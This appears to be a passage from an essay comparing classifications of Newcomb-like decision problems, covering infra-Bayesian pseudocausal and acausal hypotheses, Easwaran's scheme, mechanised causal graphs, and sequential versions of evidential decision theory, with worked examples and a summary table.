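In 2021, three years before the posts on UDT1.01, Diffractor used "acausal" in a different sense in work on Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. That theory is meant for non-realizable settings, in which the true environment isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it was unclear what it means for a learning system to operate in such a setting. Anyone who wants to prove that an AI system is aligned would also have to deal with this problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is often a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst of them.

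Diffractor divides these hypotheses into three classes:

- A causal hypothesis describes an environment that responds only to the actions the agent has taken so far.
- An acausal hypothesis describes an environment that may respond to the agent's whole policy, as a policy-selection environment does.
- A pseudocausal hypothesis describes possible courses of events from start to finish, including the agent's own actions, but does not take her policy as an input.

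A pseudocausal hypothesis can still represent some predictors, because the agent can make a course of events impossible by acting differently in it. If a distribution has her doing something her policy forbids, the theory assigns infinite reward to the contradiction. That distribution can then never be the worst case, so she can ignore it. Diffractor calls the imaginary state with this reward Nirvana.

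Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor shows how this works. (This example and the next three are reconstructions.) The hypothesis contains two courses of events. In one, the closed box is full and the agent takes only that box. In the other, it is empty and she takes both. A policy of taking one box contradicts the second course of events, which leaves only the one where she gets the million.

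In counterfactual mugging, if Omega predicts a refusal, the agent gets nothing on heads and refuses to pay on tails. An agent whose policy is to pay contradicts this scenario half the time, which is enough to rule it out. In XOR blackmail, if the predictor predicts payment, it writes to 99 in 100 homeowners, and all of them pay. A homeowner whose policy is to refuse contradicts this scenario too, which leaves her with her average loss of $100.

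In transparent Newcomb, by contrast, the predictor leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing them full. An agent who would leave the thousand behind then never sees the second box full, so nothing she does contradicts the forecast. An empty box remains her worst case despite her willingness to leave the thousand. To rule it out, the environment would have to respond to the part of her policy that covers a full second box, which she never gets to use.

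These results match Diffractor's own remarks that counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail can be pseudocausal, and that transparent Newcomb needs the acausal class but the original Newcomb's problem does not. "Acausal" in this sense therefore doesn't mean cross-branch, because counterfactual mugging, the standard cross-branch problem, is only pseudocausal, and transparent Newcomb is acausal even though its effect is retrocausal.

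Some retrocausal problems need the acausal class and others don't. Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver needs it for the same reason as transparent Newcomb, since a traveller left in the desert never gets the chance to prove the driver wrong. The mugging with a transparent envelope also needs it, because Omega ends the game before the toss if it expects a refusal. XOR blackmail doesn't, because a homeowner who would refuse still gets a letter whenever the predictor wrongly expects her to pay.

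The line also seems to depend on the predictor being perfect. Suppose a predictor who expects the agent to take both boxes still fills the second box one time in a hundred. An agent who would take one box now contradicts that forecast with probability 0.01. One hundredth of an infinite reward is still infinite, so the distribution drops out and she can count on the $990,010 that MacDermott and colleagues calculated. A slight flaw in the predictor therefore makes transparent Newcomb pseudocausal, although its effect still occurs at the same place in the tree.

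### Payoff tables and causal structures

Kenny Easwaran, the philosopher who reported von Korff's story about the beggar and the god, classifies Newcomb-like problems by their payoff table, which gives the result of each act in each state of the world, and by the causal structure that makes the act and the state correlated. The cases below are problems already described, sorted by these criteria, but the placements are not Easwaran's.

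The payoff tables are very similar. In Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and the smoking lesion problem, one act is $1,000 better in both states, but one state is worth $1 million more than the other. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner who has received the letter saves $100 by refusing, whether or not there are termites. In all four problems, the other act is correlated with the much better state.

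The two problems differ more in their causal structure. In the smoking lesion problem, something outside the agent's reasoning causes both the act and the cancer. In Newcomb's problem, whatever leads the agent to her choice also leads the predictor to its forecast.

In XOR blackmail, paying and having termites have no common cause. Suppose that half of 10,000 homeowners would pay and half would refuse, and that 50 houses in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 4,950 payers without termites and the 50 refusers with them. Among people who get letters, every refuser has termites and no payer does, even though termites are equally common in the two full groups. This is a selection effect, in which two unrelated things become correlated among cases chosen on the basis of both.

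Payoff tables are less useful for the other two problems. In transparent Newcomb, the table is the same as in the original, but the agent knows which state she is in. In counterfactual mugging, a table drawn up after the coin lands tails shows only that paying costs $10, whatever Omega predicted. The $100 appears only if the table also includes the case where the coin lands heads.

An older classification, from *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987), also relies on causal structure. In a standard problem the predictor genuinely predicts the agent's decision, while in a non-standard problem the predictor makes the forecast come true by interfering with the decision. The paper argues that common-cause examples, such as a gene that influences choice, are equivalent to the non-standard problems, and that causal and epistemic decision theories, when properly qualified, disagree only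 about the standard ones. On this view, the lesion resembles a predictor who pushes people into smoking.

One familiar version of Newcomb's problem leaves open which type it is. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* quotes it from Sobel. On Monday, a psychologist offers the agent a $1,000 bill. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if he expected her to turn the bill down. He has been wrong about only one person in 200. He may have predicted her choice by studying her childhood, or by knowing that she has a gene that predetermines it. If he relied on the gene, the 1987 paper would seem to make the case non-standard, though the payoffs and his record are the same.

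Easwaran also classifies decision theories, by the point or points at which they place a hypothetical intervention. CDT intervenes on the act and evaluates what would follow. Spohn's theory also intervenes on the earlier decision, and Yudkowsky and Soares's theory intervenes on the output of the agent's whole decision procedure. Barnett defends policy-based causal decision theory, which keeps CDT's view of causes but intervenes on the policy, because predictors and simulations respond to what an agent would do in a given situation.

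Barnett's theory also doesn't condition on some of the agent's observations. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that a theory can't otherwise take proper account of predictors, and that this omission becomes a virtue when an agent has to give others reliable assurances. Parfit's traveller has to do this when she promises to pay.

A theory may also allow more than one point of intervention. Easwaran notes that some theories then imply a conflict between different notions of rationality, all of which matter. On such a theory, keeping the money could be the traveller's best act and being someone who pays her best policy, with no further fact about what she should do. This describes the disagreement well but doesn't help her decide whether to pay when she reaches the cash machine.

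### Separating a decision from the rule behind it

An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs, which add a second node for each variable. This node, called the variable's mechanism, sets how the variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the rule to the decision and another runs from the rule to the prediction's mechanism. That mechanism determines the prediction, and no arrow runs from the decision to the prediction.

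The main theories differ in what they do to this graph. *U* is utility, *D* the decision, *R* the decision rule and *Obs* what the agent has observed. Writing "do" before a variable means setting it from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into it.

- EDT calculates *E*[*U* | *D*, *Obs*].
- CDT calculates *E*[*U* | do(*D*), *Obs*].
- Updateless CDT calculates *E*[*U* | do(*R*)].

A CDT agent cuts the arrow from her rule to her decision, so she doesn't treat the decision as evidence about the prediction. An EDT agent keeps the arrow, so she can reason from her decision back to her rule, and from the rule forward to the prediction and the money. If the box is transparent, she already knows the prediction, so her decision gives her no further evidence about it and she takes both boxes. An updateless CDT agent sets the rule itself, which affects the money through both the decision and the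 prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues stress that an updateless agent makes two changes. She evaluates rules instead of single decisions, and she stops conditioning on what she has observed. An agent who evaluated rules but still conditioned on seeing a full box would take both boxes. They say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which the first change makes any difference without the second.

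They classify theories along two axes. A theory is updateless or updateful, depending on whether it makes these changes. It is also evidential, causal or functional, where a functional theory follows logical as well as physical dependence. This gives six theories, and each problem in the paper separates them in a different place:

- In the original Newcomb's problem, every theory except updateful CDT takes one box.
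- In transparent Newcomb, the three updateless theories take one box and the three updateful ones take both.
- In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both causal theories defect and the other four cooperate.

Transparent Newcomb therefore tests whether a theory is updateless, and the twin problem tests what the theory counts as dependence. Garrabrant earlier proposed a third axis, which is whether an agent sees herself as choosing for one physical body or for every system that runs the same algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues drop this axis because it seems to make no difference to an evidential theory. They also think updateless EDT could probably replace the functional theory in practice, because it needs only ordinary statistical evidence and seems to give different answers from the functional theory only in doubtful cases such as the smoking lesion.

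The paper doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, and it mentions XOR blackmail only to say that updateful EDT and the updateful functional theory "intuitively disagree" about it. The paper's formula for the functional theory doesn't obviously produce that disagreement. A homeowner who first imagines that she refuses, which logically changes the forecast, and only then takes account of the letter will conclude that she has termites, just as an EDT agent would. To reach a different answer, she has to estimate the chance of termites from the letter first and hold that estimate fixed while she compares her options.

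*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* starts one step earlier, with the decision theory that the agent follows. The paper compares whole populations in Newcomb's problem. It also proves, more generally, that a population following CDT does at least as well as one following EDT if each theory's followers have correct beliefs about the quantities they use and their theory affects their utility only through their acts.

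The smoking lesion problem meets the second condition, because following one theory or another doesn't change anyone's lesion. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet it if the agent's decision theory causally affects the forecast. A predictor who looks only at age, sex and education would make the same forecast even if someone changed the agent's theory. One who also watches her eye movements or brain activity might notice the change.

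The paper also proposes personal decision theory, in which each agent tries to maximise her own utility instead of the average for people like her. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, including the 40% it harms. If everyone follows personal decision theory with correct beliefs, only the 60% smoke. Under the paper's two conditions, no theory does better. In Newcomb's problem, though, followers of personal decision theory take both boxes, as followers of CDT do.

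Failing the second condition doesn't always count against CDT. The condition also fails in XOR blackmail, which the paper mentions but doesn't analyse. Suppose all homeowners were forced to pay whenever a letter came. Those whose theory had led the predictor to expect a refusal would get letters only when they had termites, and would lose $101 on average. Those whose theory had led it to expect payment would lose $199. The theory therefore affects utility other than through the act. But when homeowners are free to choose, a CDT population loses $100 on average and an EDT population loses $199.

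### The next action or the whole policy as evidence

EDT treats an agent's choice as evidence, but an agent with several choices ahead of her could count only her next action as evidence or her whole plan. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* defines a version of EDT for each option. An action-evidential agent predicts her next observation from the history so far and the action she is about to take. A policy-evidential agent also uses what she would do later, in every situation that might still arise. The two versions agree whenever only one decision remains, so they both take one box in Newcomb's problem.

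They disagree in a longer version of the problem about the parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If she doesn't, she may later meet a kitten and have to decide whether to stroke it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all people have the parasite and that half of those who skip the doctor meet a kitten. Of those who meet one, 80% of people with the parasite stroke it, compared with 20% of people without it. If we include those who never meet a kitten, 60% of people with the parasite and 90% of people without it act consistently with a policy of leaving any kitten alone. A policy-evidential agent with this policy therefore lowers her estimate of the chance that she has the parasite from 50% to 40% before any kitten appears. An action-evidential agent keeps her estimate at 50% until she meets one. In the paper's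 own example, the policy-evidential agent skips the doctor for this reason, while the action-evidential agent goes to the doctor.

CDT has only one sequential version. The paper proves that intervening on all of an agent's future actions gives the same forecast of her next observation as intervening on the next action alone, because interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state.

Treating the whole policy as evidence doesn't make EDT updateless, because the paper requires a policy-evidential agent's plan to be time consistent, which means that each part must still be the best choice when she gets there. Without this requirement, she might be able to influence her past as a UDT agent does. For example, she could plan to do something very unusual if it rained, so that histories with rain became less likely. But the unusual action will usually be a bad idea if it does rain, so the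 plan usually fails the requirement. She also can't plan to pay Parfit's driver, because paying is not her best choice once she is in the city.

In one of the paper's variants of Newcomb's problem, the agent can commit to taking one box by paying $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both. Neither kind of EDT agent needs the contract, but a CDT agent buys it before the prediction is made and, if the predictor is reliable, ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000.

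In another variant, the agent is allowed to look inside the closed box before choosing. Both kinds of EDT agent refuse to look, for the same reason that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in transparent Newcomb. A CDT agent doesn't care whether she looks.

Whether a problem separates CDT from EDT can also depend on how it is modelled. Suppose a model leaves out the hidden contents of the box and says only that taking one box is followed by a million 99% of the time. The paper shows that CDT then agrees with action-evidential EDT, so even a CDT agent takes one box. The EDT agents' choices don't change. The paper says it is an open question how to decide what belongs in the hidden state.

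### Whether the agent has already observed the effect

EDT and UDT agents both take one box in the original Newcomb's problem, but only the UDT agent does so when the boxes are transparent, because the agent then sees what the predictor did before choosing. In Diffractor's wording, the decision's effect is retrocausal in both problems, so sorting problems by whether EDT and UDT agree splits the retrocausal ones into two groups.

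Other retrocausal problems differ in whether the agent has observed the outcome before deciding. The traveller in the city has already observed her rescue, so she should keep the money according to EDT and pay according to UDT. In the version of the termite story where the predictor releases termites into the houses of people it expects to refuse, the homeowner can't see whether the termites are there, and should pay according to both theories.

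The theories disagree again in ordinary XOR blackmail, where the agent observes the arrival of the letter. Seeing the letter turns an EDT agent's choice into evidence about termites, whereas seeing a full box stops her choice from being evidence about the money. If she chose a policy before any letter came, she would refuse to pay, as a UDT agent would.

The positional test sorts effects in nearly the same way. If the tree contains only what the agent observes, an effect is causal if it changes something she hasn't yet seen, retrocausal if it changes the chances of something she has already seen, and cross-branch if it changes the chances of something her observations have ruled out. An EDT agent considers only effects that are causal in this sense, so she takes one box when that box is closed but refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

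An agent can also see an effect imperfectly. Suppose the closed box has a cloudy window, and her impression of whether the box is full is right 99% of the time. The predictor is also 99% accurate, and it forecasts what she would do if the box looked full. Now suppose the box does look full. If she takes one box, it almost certainly holds the million, and she expects $999,898. If she takes both, either the prediction or her impression was wrong. These mistakes are equally likely, so the box has an even chance of being full and she expects $501,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box even though it looks full. She would take both only if the window misled her less than about once in 99,000 times.

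The line is reliable only when something models how the agent decides. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent hasn't observed whether she has the lesion, but standard EDT still seems to disagree with UDT, since a UDT agent smokes if she thinks her decision doesn't influence the lesion. The line also differs from Demski's distinction between all-upside and mixed-upside cases, since EDT and UDT disagree about both XOR blackmail, which is all-upside, and counterfactual mugging, which is mixed.

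The table compares the schemes, with Diffractor's classification in the top row. A dash means there is no stated verdict.

| Scheme | What it sorts, and by what | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffractor's three kinds | Effects, by where they occur | Retrocausal by the wording, causal by the positional test | Retrocausal | Cross-branch | Retrocausal |
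| Infra-Bayesian classes | Hypotheses, by whether the environment may depend on the policy | Pseudocausal | Acausal | Pseudocausal | Pseudocausal |
| Easwaran's classification | Problems, by payoff table and causal structure; theories, by point of intervention | – | – | – | – |
| Mechanised causal graphs | Theories, by kind of dependence and use of observations | All but updateful CDT take one box | Only updateless theories take one box | – | Updateful EDT and functional theory disagree |
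| Decision theory as a cause | Problems, by whether the theory affects utility only through the act | Not only through the act, if the forecast responds to the theory | – | – | – |
| Sequential EDT | Theories, by whether the next action or the whole policy is evidence | Both versions take one box | Both versions take both boxes after looking | – | – |
| Observed or unobserved | Effects, by whether the agent has already seen the result | EDT and UDT agree | They disagree | They disagree | They disagree |
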